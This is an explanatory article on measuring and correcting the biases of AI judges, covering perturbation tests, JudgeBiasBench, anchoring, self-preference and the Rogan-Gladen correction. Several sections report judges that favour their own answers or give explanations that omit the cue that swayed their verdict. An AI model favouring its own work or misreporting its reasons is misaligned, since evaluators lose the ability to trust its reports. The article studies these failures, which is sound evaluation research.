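| | Right with the citation | Wrong with the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 136 | 24 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 30 |

Researchers summarize results like this one in several ways. The verdict changed in 34 of 200 pairs, or 17%. Of the 160 verdicts that were originally right, 24 became wrong, or 15%. Accuracy fell only from 80% to 73%, because 10 other verdicts went from wrong to right. Figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

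Some verdicts would have changed even without the citation. If the tester sends the original 200 prompts again and 8 verdicts change (4%), the citation accounts for about 13 of the 17 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the "excess". It slightly underestimates the citation's effect, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the citation caused.

If the two versions differ only in the citation, the citation must have caused the extra changes. But the test doesn't measure how often the cue occurs in real answers. If 2% of real pairs have a dubious citation only on the worse answer, a 7-point loss on those pairs lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points. If one of the systems under test adds a citation to everything it writes, however, the same sensitivity could decide which system wins.

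### Label-based tests

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers that use headings and bullet points and 100 that use plain paragraphs, and experts label all 200.

| | Formatted answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Right answers passed | 48 of 50 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong answers passed | 20 of 50 | 6 of 30 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 69% |
| Net error | +18 points | −1 point |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |

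The judge passes both kinds of answer at nearly the same rate, although the plain answers are correct much more often. These error rates are useful because they come from real answers, in which each cue appears at its natural frequency.

However, the tester doesn't know why the judge is lenient with formatted answers, which may also be longer or respond to harder questions. In a perturbation test, the tester removes the headings and bullet points from the same 100 answers, keeps the words, and runs the judge again. If specificity rises to about 0.80, the formatting caused the leniency. If it stays at 0.60, the cause is probably something else.

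A small net error can also hide many mistakes. On plain answers the judge makes 13 mistakes, but because it fails 7 right answers and passes 6 wrong ones, the net error is only one answer. Specificity estimates are also imprecise because calibration sets contain few wrong answers. The specificity of 0.60 is based on 50 wrong answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.72. The specificity of 0.80 is based on only 30, so the difference between the two could still be due to chance.

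### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues used perturbation tests to build JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 4,504 altered pairs of answers that covers 12 biases. They started with pairs that people had already compared, then altered them to give the judge a reason to prefer the worse answer.

| Type of bias | Biases | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | length, authority (citations), beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Added the feature to the worse answer and weakened it in the better one |
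| Context | bandwagon, superficial reflection | Added a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, or put a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" just before it |
| Presentation | position | Moved the worse answer to first place |
| Diversity | gender, race | Added a statement of the writer's identity to the better answer |

The benchmark's main measure counts only the verdicts that were right to begin with, in order to separate bias from mistakes that the judge would have made anyway:

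bias sensitivity rate = right verdicts that became wrong / all verdicts that were right

In the citation example, this is 24/160, or 15%. Across 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. The overall rate hides large differences between biases. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 30.5% of its right verdicts in the length test but only 5.6% in the authority test.

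A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor guide to its bias sensitivity rate. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, were both right on about 83% of unaltered pairs, but their bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. One likely reason is that a biased judge can still choose correctly on unaltered pairs. For example, if better answers also tend to have better formatting, a judge that relies on formatting will usually be right. JudgeBiasBench reverses that link, so relying on formatting leads to the wrong choice.

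A judge can also be right by a narrow margin. Reward models score each answer, and the alterations reduced Skywork's average gap between the better and the worse answer from 9.15 to 8.54, or by 7%. The other model's gap fell from 1.44 to 0.92, or by 36%.

A bias sometimes raises a judge's measured accuracy. In the unaltered pairs of the position test, the better answer always came first. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 83% of them, compared with 57% of the unaltered pairs in the bandwagon test. Much of that gap is probably due to a preference for the first answer, since it lost 53% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer moved to first place.

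The bias sensitivity rate has two weaknesses. It doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 right verdicts but gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. The rate also includes random changes, because the researchers didn't subtract the changes that occur when a judge receives the same prompt twice. The Skywork model lost 288 right verdicts and gained 243, and a difference of that size could be chance. Its 11.4% sensitivity rate therefore doesn't establish that the alterations shifted its verdicts in one direction overall, though they may have done so for particular biases.

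### Decision models compared with conventional judges

A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Developers have started using these models as judges because they are fast and cheap. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues compared eight of these models with seven conventional judges, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. The median 2026 conventional judge cost 37 times as much per verdict as the median decision model and took six times as long.

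The researchers used the data and perturbations from CALM, a catalogue of 12 judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Nine of the 12 can occur in a model that writes no text, and the researchers added three tests. Each judge received the same 13,251 altered prompts once and the 972 original prompts twice. The researchers counted a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess was above 5 verdicts per 100. Of 88 combinations of a decision model and a test, 81 had a statistically significant excess, but only 43 passed this threshold.

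| What the researchers changed | Decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 conventional judges with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 8 | 5 |
| Order of the answers | 8 | 0 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
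| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 5 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 0 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 1 | 1 |
| Note on one assistant's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Note on one assistant's favourite food | 0 | 1 |
| Note that one assistant is a software engineer | 0 | 0 |

Broken reasoning is an exception in this table, because it should change the verdict. There the researchers counted the verdicts that stayed the same.

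Every decision model still has the order bias that conventional judges have largely lost. Turning a language model into a decision model can also make a bias worse. Perplexity Decider and Clef are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the conventional judges. A claimed majority changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for the two decision models. The study doesn't establish which part of the conversion is responsible.

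Repeating the original prompts made a large difference to the comparison between decision models and conventional judges. If the researchers had counted only changed verdicts, the median decision model would have looked more robust than the median 2026 conventional judge in eight of 11 tests. After they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on repeated prompts, it looked more robust in only three, because most decision models hardly ever change a verdict at random. Solar Decide, which changed about one verdict in ten when prompts from one of the two datasets were repeated, had the fewest biases of the eight decision models. But its randomness widened the confidence intervals, and seven of its 12 results were unclear.

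The software engineer note served as a control. The median decision model changed 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance when a note described an assistant as, for example, female or a refugee, and 4 when the note said "software engineer". Without the control, a tester might have attributed the small effect to the identity rather than to the extra sentence.

The result also depends on which answer carries the cue. Both kinds of judge tended to penalize the invented citations. The median accuracy of the decision models rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. For the 2026 conventional judges, it rose from 67% to 89% and fell to 31%. A tester who had put citations only on worse answers could have concluded that the citations did not harm accuracy.

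In JudgeBiasBench's authority test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a bias sensitivity rate of only 3.1%, which could mean that it either ignored the test's citations or penalized them.

Counting changed verdicts also misses smaller shifts in probability. In the tests of tone, order, citations and claimed majorities, the median decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts matter if the probability serves as a score or a training reward, but not if the evaluator uses only the verdict. Most changed verdicts were close calls. In nine of the tests combined, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and a citation on the better answer were exceptions, and changed even confident verdicts.

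### When the altered answer really is better

A perturbation test assumes that the alteration doesn't change which answer is better. This is easy to guarantee when the tester swaps the order of two answers, but much harder when a language model rewrites one of them.

Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem when they made similar pairs to train judges to resist bias. One user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better answer politely offered a debate and asked for a topic. A language model was supposed to write a worse answer with attractive formatting, but it wrote a useful guide to arguing well, which a judge would have been right to prefer. The researchers removed this pair with a filter that used GPT-4o to check whether the better answer was still better. For most of the tests in JudgeBiasBench itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same check. Two PhD students then examined 100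 of the rewritten pairs left in the benchmark and found that the original order still held in 97. The formatting test had two failures in a sample of just 16 pairs, so it may contain more bad pairs than the other tests.

The benchmark uses an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter its pairs. If the new formatting misleads Gemini, the filter removes the pair, even though the pair is a valid test. The filter kept only 291 of the 500 pairs in the length test. Some of the 209 it removed may have been among the most misleading, so the benchmark could underestimate biases that other judges share with Gemini.

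The emotional rewrites in the CALM data raise a similar doubt. In that part of the data, both answers are correct and differ mainly in clarity. Rewriting the better answer in a sad, angry, fearful or cheerful tone cut the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and that of the 2026 conventional judges from 97% to 30%. But the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in which conventional verdicts changed, which means that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The judges may share a weakness, or some of the rewrites may have ruined the answer. Nobody has asked people to compare the rewritten pairs, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

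It is equally unclear whether the response to citations is a bias. One invented quotation had Nelson Mandela commenting in 1994 on the last step in how a bird leaves its nest, and it seems reasonable to penalize an answer for that. A test with real citations would be more informative.

### Spelling noise that looks like bias

A rewrite that changes an answer's tone may also correct its spelling, and spelling alone can affect a judge's verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that look for social bias in text. Each of its 3,822 items describes two named people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. One item describes two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. A language model answered each question, and the judge decided whether the answer favoured one person, the other or neither.

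The researchers then added typos or informal spelling to the responses, or removed punctuation. The table shows the results for typos in roughly three words out of ten, the level the researchers consider closest to real user text. "Biased" means that the judge classified the response as favouring one of the two people, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral | Change in share judged biased |
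|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | +2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | +0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | +0.2 points |

An evaluator using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge would measure more social bias in a text with typing errors than in the same text without them, so that judge's bias profile should include spelling. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two kinds of change was no larger than chance would produce.

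The results for Llama-3.1-8B don't depend on a few odd questions. The items come from only 42 questions with different names filled in. When the researchers combined several kinds of noise, verdicts changed from neutral to biased more often than the reverse for 41 of those questions. The explanation is less certain. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole context to decide that a text is neutral, but only a fragment to decide that it is biased. But the typos also affected people's names, so a judge may have matched a misspelled name to the wrong person. The study measured whether verdicts stayed the same, not whether they were right, and the researchers didn't check that the noisy texts kept their meaning.

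### Wrong labels can create a difference between conditions

Label-based tests have a different weakness, which is that experts disagree and some of their labels are wrong. Even random errors can make a judge look worse in one condition than in another.

Suppose a judge is perfect, but the experts mislabel 10% of answers at random. In one subject, the system under test answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The experts call 60 of the right answers and 360 of the 400 wrong answers wrong. Of those 420 answers, the judge fails only the 360 that really are wrong, so its specificity appears to be 360/420, or 0.86.

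In an easier subject, the system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The experts now mark 90 right answers and 90 wrong answers as wrong. The judge marks only 90 of these 180 as wrong, so its specificity appears to be 0.50. The judge and the experts' error rate haven't changed, but a tester would think the judge misses half of the mistakes in this subject.

A second expert's review of the labels helps only if it includes some cases on which the judge and the first expert agreed. If it covers only the disagreements, it can correct labels in the judge's favour but can't uncover mistakes that the judge and the first expert both made.

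Perturbation tests are less affected by this problem, because a tester can count changed verdicts without knowing which answer is better. Lukassen and colleagues note that some answers labeled as worse in their data may be just as good as the alternative. This affects their accuracy figures but not the number of changed verdicts. JudgeBiasBench's bias sensitivity rate, however, depends on the labels because it includes only verdicts that were initially correct.

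### Explanations that omit the cue

Looking for bad reasons in the judge's explanations would take less work, and in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how much this method would miss. They gave six judges, all now several generations old, 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each answer they added an invented detail about its origin, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the details and ran the judge again. They also checked whether the judge's explanations mentioned the detail.

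On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer 71 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 date than when it had the 1950 date. None of its explanations of its choices mentioned the date. On the factual explanations, the same swap changed GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and it never mentioned the date either. The judges also tended to favour answers labelled "human" over those labelled "LLM", but they mentioned the label in at most about 2% of their explanations.

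These are net differences, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and the share of changed verdicts may be higher. A date may also be relevant to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. But if the date was a good reason to prefer an answer, the judge's explanation should have mentioned it.

Judges that did mention the date were not much better. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of its explanations of factual verdicts, and its choices still moved by 32 points. On the creative texts, it mentioned the date in only 5% of explanations, but its choices moved by 29 points.

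A judge's mention of a cue doesn't prove that the cue affected its verdict, either. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, dismissed it as irrelevant to accuracy, and chose the better answer. To find out whether such a claim affects the verdict, a tester has to run the judge with and without it.

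## How much does the bias change from one condition to another?

A judge's bias can be several times larger in one subject than in another, and two judges scoring the same answers can err in opposite directions. Researchers have mostly measured these differences one condition at a time, with judges from 2024 and 2025. The studies use different scales, so a shift of 0.4 in one may be much larger or smaller than the same shift in another.

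### The subject of the question

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same cues on nine benchmarks. They took 500 questions from each, collected answers from six models, and had a judge score every answer from 1 to 10, with and without each cue. One cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Another attributed the answer to someone from a group with a bad reputation, such as extremists. The table shows how far five of the cues moved the mean score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

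| Benchmark | Most reviewers disliked the answer | Author from a disliked group | Negative citation cue | Negative tone | Answer "carefully revised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | −1.21 | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.04 | +0.41 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | −1.45 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.08 | +0.92 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.04 | −0.73 | −1.03 | −0.11 | +0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −2.46 | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.06 | +0.62 |
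| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | −1.03 | −0.56 | −1.25 | −0.05 | +1.08 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −1.38 | −0.63 | −1.18 | −0.09 | +1.15 |
| ARC (school science) | −2.13 | −0.73 | −0.46 | −0.07 | +0.79 |
| SocialMaze (social reasoning) | −1.55 | −1.86 | −0.32 | −0.06 | +0.74 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | −1.75 | −2.03 | −1.05 | −0.04 | +0.74 |

Negative tone had almost no effect on any benchmark. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.07, so the small differences in tone's effect between benchmarks could be chance, and a single estimate would be enough for all nine. The note about the author's group lowered an answer's score by 0.55 to 0.77 points on seven benchmarks, but by about 2 points on the two that deal with social situations.

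The claim about reviewers lowered scores on every benchmark, but more than twice as much on CommonsenseQA as on PubMedQA. GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps of reasoning, had one of the smaller shifts, even though Xu and colleagues describe the effect as peaking on reasoning benchmarks. The citation cue, which they link to knowledge-intensive subjects, had a large effect on BBQ and a small one on school science. A bias profile with one row for "reasoning" and one for "knowledge" would average over benchmarks whose shifts differ by a factor of two or more.

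Even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the mean score on all nine benchmarks, by 0.18 to 0.78 points.

The researchers also examined the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Each type of bias shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding this shift to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered the score as if the cue were there, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer restored most of the lost score. Using the direction for a different bias had less than half the effect, but still several times the effect of a random direction. The biases therefore seem to be related but distinct.

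These internal directions carried over to new subjects fairly well. A simple detector used them to predict which negative cues would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random distorted case above a random undistorted one, with 0.5 for guessing) was 0.85 on benchmarks used in its training and 0.82 on three new ones. A more complex detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.75. Both detectors need access to the judge's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer.

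### The judge

Xu and colleagues measured average shifts for seven judges, but broke the results down by subject and cue only for Llama-3.1-8B. Negative cues lowered the scores of all seven, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues raised scores by at most 0.24 on average, even excluding the two that backfired. Negative cues therefore shifted every judge's scores more than positive cues did, but the size of the drop varied between judges by a factor of more than two.

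The direction of length bias depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on two existing benchmarks, with 400 and 200 cases, and on 375 specially constructed pairs. In the results, positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the more concise answer, at −0.12. Between 88% and 100% of the time, all five chose a complete answer over one that Soumik had cut short, so Claude's preference for concise answers was not a general preference for short text.

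Suppose an evaluator compares a wordy system with a terse one, then switches the judge from Gemini Flash to Claude Sonnet 4. The wordy system goes from having an advantage to having a small disadvantage, though neither system has changed. Applying a length correction measured on Gemini Flash would increase that disadvantage by taking more points from the wordy system.

A bias can vary widely in size even when its direction is more stable. The judges mostly preferred Markdown formatting to plain prose, but the strength of this style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Position bias was at most 0.04 in all five judges.

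The effect of debiasing also depends on the judge. One of the nine strategies Soumik tried raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Llama's gain of 4.5 points was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been due to chance. The strategy may still help those judges, since a real gain of two or three points would be hard to detect with a few hundred cases. But evaluators have no good reason to expect a gain as large as Claude's from another model.

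### The task

People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tests whether an earlier score has this effect on AI judges. This matters when a judge scores each draft of a system's work, because the previous score often stays in the prompt.

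The researchers used 20 answers written by GPT-5.2, five for each of four tasks. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave a random previous score below 4. The answer itself never changed. The table compares this condition with one in which the prompt gave no history.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
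|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Averaged over the judges, the drop was 0.34 points for factual questions, 0.32 for summaries, 0.28 for creative writing and only 0.05 for code review. The difference between code review and each of the other tasks was statistically significant. However, the study used five texts per task. It made 192,000 calls to the judges, but repeating the same texts thousands of times can't show how other code reviews would fare.

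The size of a score bias is also a poor guide to its effect on decisions. Gemma-2-9B's mean score fell by less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its pass rate fell by nearly twice as much. A small drop in scores can change many decisions when many scores lie just above the pass mark.

The judges weren't told that the earlier scores were random. A human marker might reasonably take a genuine earlier score into account, since it carries some information. But the judges' response didn't always depend on what the earlier score was. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the first digit switched from 5 to 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one of the summaries, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The researchers call the first pattern "threshold-like", but the difference between the two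 texts suggests that even the form of this bias varies.

They then tried telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. This didn't help on the summary, where the drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. The warning did work when GPT-4.1 classified 219 business messages by whether they complied with the rules. A false earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the false label. An evaluator who tested the warning only on the messages might have assumed it solved the problem, so it is safer to leave the old score out of the prompt.

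### The criterion and the language

A judge may score an answer accurately on some criteria and be far off on others. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians on 524 responses to questions from community health workers. Five AI systems and other local clinicians had written the responses. The judges and the six clinicians used the same 11 criteria, such as logical reasoning and likelihood of harm, on a scale of 1 to 5. The six clinicians discussed any scores more than one point apart, so the reference scores are partly negotiated.

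The researchers counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 matched on the most criteria, 4 of 11. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched on 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, on none. Gemini was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. Claude was too lenient on some criteria and too harsh on others, so its overall scores came close to the clinicians' even though it differed from them on most criteria.

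Nearly all the judges gave every response a perfect score on potential for demographic bias. The clinicians saw bias in some responses, though they disagreed with each other. A judge that always gives the same score can't help an evaluator find the biased responses. The judges were also too forgiving of irrelevant content (except for GPT-5), but not of missing information. Asking only for a single "completeness" score would hide that difference.

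Combining judges helped only slightly. A panel weighted to bring its combined scores as close as possible to the clinicians' matched them on 5 criteria, while an equally weighted panel matched on just 1. Neither panel could detect demographic bias, because all the judges missed it. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.53 among the judges and 0.32 among the clinicians, but only 0.22 between judges and clinicians. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

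Other medical tests have given much better results. Williams and colleagues contrast their findings with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria. In HealthBench, the judge checks whether a response meets requirements written for that particular case, such as naming the right dose, whereas the judge using the Rwandan rubric rated broad qualities. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), the scores that OpenAI's o3-mini gave clinical summaries had a median difference of zero from human evaluators' scores and an intraclass correlation with them of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results suggest that "medicine" is too broad to be a single condition in a bias profile. The type of document and the wording of the criteria seem to matter at least as much as the field, though no study has varied them separately while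 keeping the judge and the cases fixed.

The Rwandan study also compared English with Kinyarwanda, the country's main language. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma was more lenient than in English, and its scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians'. GPT-5 was harsher, and its scores were 0.12 points further away. Claude's scores were only slightly further away, and GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. The Kinyarwanda sample had only 108 responses, and they came from different cases than the English ones, which may explain part of the change. Still, applying the same correction for Kinyarwanda to every judge would improve some judges' scores and worsen others'.

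### The quality of the work

A judge may be too generous to weak work and too strict with strong work. Times Higher Education describes a study in the journal *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education* that found this pattern when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria, using four different prompts. ChatGPT tended to give low-scoring essays higher marks than human markers had, and high-scoring essays lower marks. Its marks for middling essays were closest to the human marks. Its average overall marks were also fairly close, despite large differences on individual criteria, much as with Claude in Rwanda.

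Some of this squeeze towards the middle could appear even if ChatGPT marked as well as a person. Suppose two human markers both give an average of 60, with the same spread, and their marks have a correlation of 0.6. Essays that the first marker puts at 80 will get about 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 72 from the second, and essays that the first puts at 40 will get about 48. The top essays got their high marks partly because the first marker was generous, and a second marker is unlikely to be generous to the same essays. Showing that the AI itself squeezes marks towards the middle requires a second human marker for the same essays. According to the study, human markers vary a lot.

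If the judge does pull scores toward the average, it also shrinks the differences between systems. A judge that halves every essay's distance from the average turns a 20-mark gap between two systems into a 10-mark gap. Subtracting the judge's average error from every score would leave the gap at 10 marks.

Pass-or-fail judges have this problem even when their error rates are constant. In the earlier example, the judge passed 74% of the long answers from a system that was right 60% of the time and 86% of those from a system that was right 90% of the time, so a true gap of 30 points shrank to 12.

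### Who wrote the answer

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because those answers are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

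Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. It got a point for self-preference only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own:

self-preference = share of own answers chosen twice − share of designated answers chosen twice

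LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, had the strongest preference for its own answers (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. An evaluator who assumed that every judge favours its own answers would get the direction of the bias wrong for nearly half of these models.

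A self-preference score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is reliable. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but it almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, and it picked the right answer only 51% of the time when one was clearly better. Thirteen of the 20 models passed the researchers' test of basic competence, which required 80% accuracy on clear-cut pairs. Of those 13, six had a self-preference above 0.08, four were below −0.08, and three were in between. Self-preference can also change between versions of a model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024 and its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226, so an evaluator who upgraded would have replaced a nearly neutral judge with a strongly biased one.

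Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues claim it does. Suppose a judge prefers answers with bullet points and uses them more than other models do. It will often choose its own answers for that reason. In comparisons between two other models, the designated answer is no more likely than its rival to have bullet points, so the baseline stays below 0.5 and the judge appears to favour itself. Such a judge would favour any system that writes as it does, so barring it from grading its own answers would remove only part of the problem.

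*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) provides some evidence that judges' preference for their own answers depends on how the answers are worded. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but paraphrasing the answers to remove all stylistic cues could reverse the effect. Disguising authorship more thoroughly therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge fairer.

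Asking for more structured verdicts also reduces bias more in some models than in others. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been much smaller.

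People also have authorship biases. In the Rwandan study, the odds that clinicians gave a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for responses by other clinicians as for responses by AI systems. The corresponding ratio was 1.66 for Gemini rating its own model family and 1.23 for GPT-5 rating its own. MedGemma rated its own family lower. These ratios don't control for quality, and the clinicians may have had good reasons for their preference. But if they were partial to human writing, a fair judge would look biased towards AI when compared with their ratings.

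### What carries over between studies

A judge that resists one bias may be very susceptible to another, so one overall robustness rating could hide the difference. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had the smallest average response to negative cues of any judge, while Llama-3.1-8B was among the most easily swayed, taking off more than a point and a half when told that reviewers disliked an answer. In the anchoring tests, where judges were told that an earlier judge had given the answer a low score, GPT-4.1 had the second-largest drop in score and Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable drop.

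Larger models aren't reliably less biased either. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, including within the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters). Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. In their Llama results, the bias moved further from zero as size increased, from −0.001 at 3 billion parameters to −0.060 at 8 billion and −0.151 at 70 billion, although the two smaller models failed the competence test. Anchoring showed no steady trend with size in the same three models.

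Results for length also conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers in Soumik's tests, but Claude Opus 4.1 strongly favoured long ones in Williams and colleagues' study in Rwanda. Each extra standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher rating from Opus by 2.57, enough to raise a 50% chance to 72%. The multiplier was 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. The prompt told the judges not to let length affect their scores. The two studies differed in method as well as in the Claude model used. Soumik expanded existing answers, while Williams and colleagues compared responses that naturally varied in length, and a longer medical response may contain more useful advice.

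The effect of tone is just as inconsistent. Tone had almost no negative effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but emotional rewrites changed the verdicts of every judge that Lukassen and colleagues tested in 2026. The rewrites probably differed in strength, so cues with the same name may not be the same condition.

The studies of subject, task, criterion and authorship tested no judges newer than the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers have since replaced. The exact shifts they measured are therefore poor estimates for judges in use today. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested had lost some biases and kept others, so an evaluator can't assume that an upgrade shrinks every bias by the same amount.

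## How can scores be corrected for known errors?

An evaluator who knows how often a judge passes right and wrong answers can estimate the true accuracy from the overall pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it applies equally well to AI judges. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, directly measures the judge's average error instead of its pass rates on right and wrong answers. With a good judge, either method can give a much more precise estimate than a few hundred human labels alone, but with a weak judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less precise than one from the labels alone.

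### Working back from the pass rate

The example with short and long answers used this relation:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain accuracy turns it into a straight line:

pass rate = accuracy × J + (1 − specificity)

A system that gets everything wrong still has a pass rate of 1 − specificity, and each extra point of accuracy adds J points to that. Solving for accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

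accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Short answers: (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60

Long answers: (0.74 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60

The formula corrects the pass rates of 61% and 74% to the true rate of 60%. It also recovers differences between systems that the judge's errors shrank. A system that is right 90% of the time had a pass rate of 86% on long answers, which the formula corrects to (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.90. The 12-point gap in pass rate between this system and the one that is right 60% of the time becomes the true gap of 30 points.

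The judge has to pass right answers more often than wrong ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because otherwise J is zero or negative. The formula can also return impossible values, such as an accuracy of −12.5% for a pass rate of 45% on long answers. Such a result means chance skewed the sample or the error rates are wrong.

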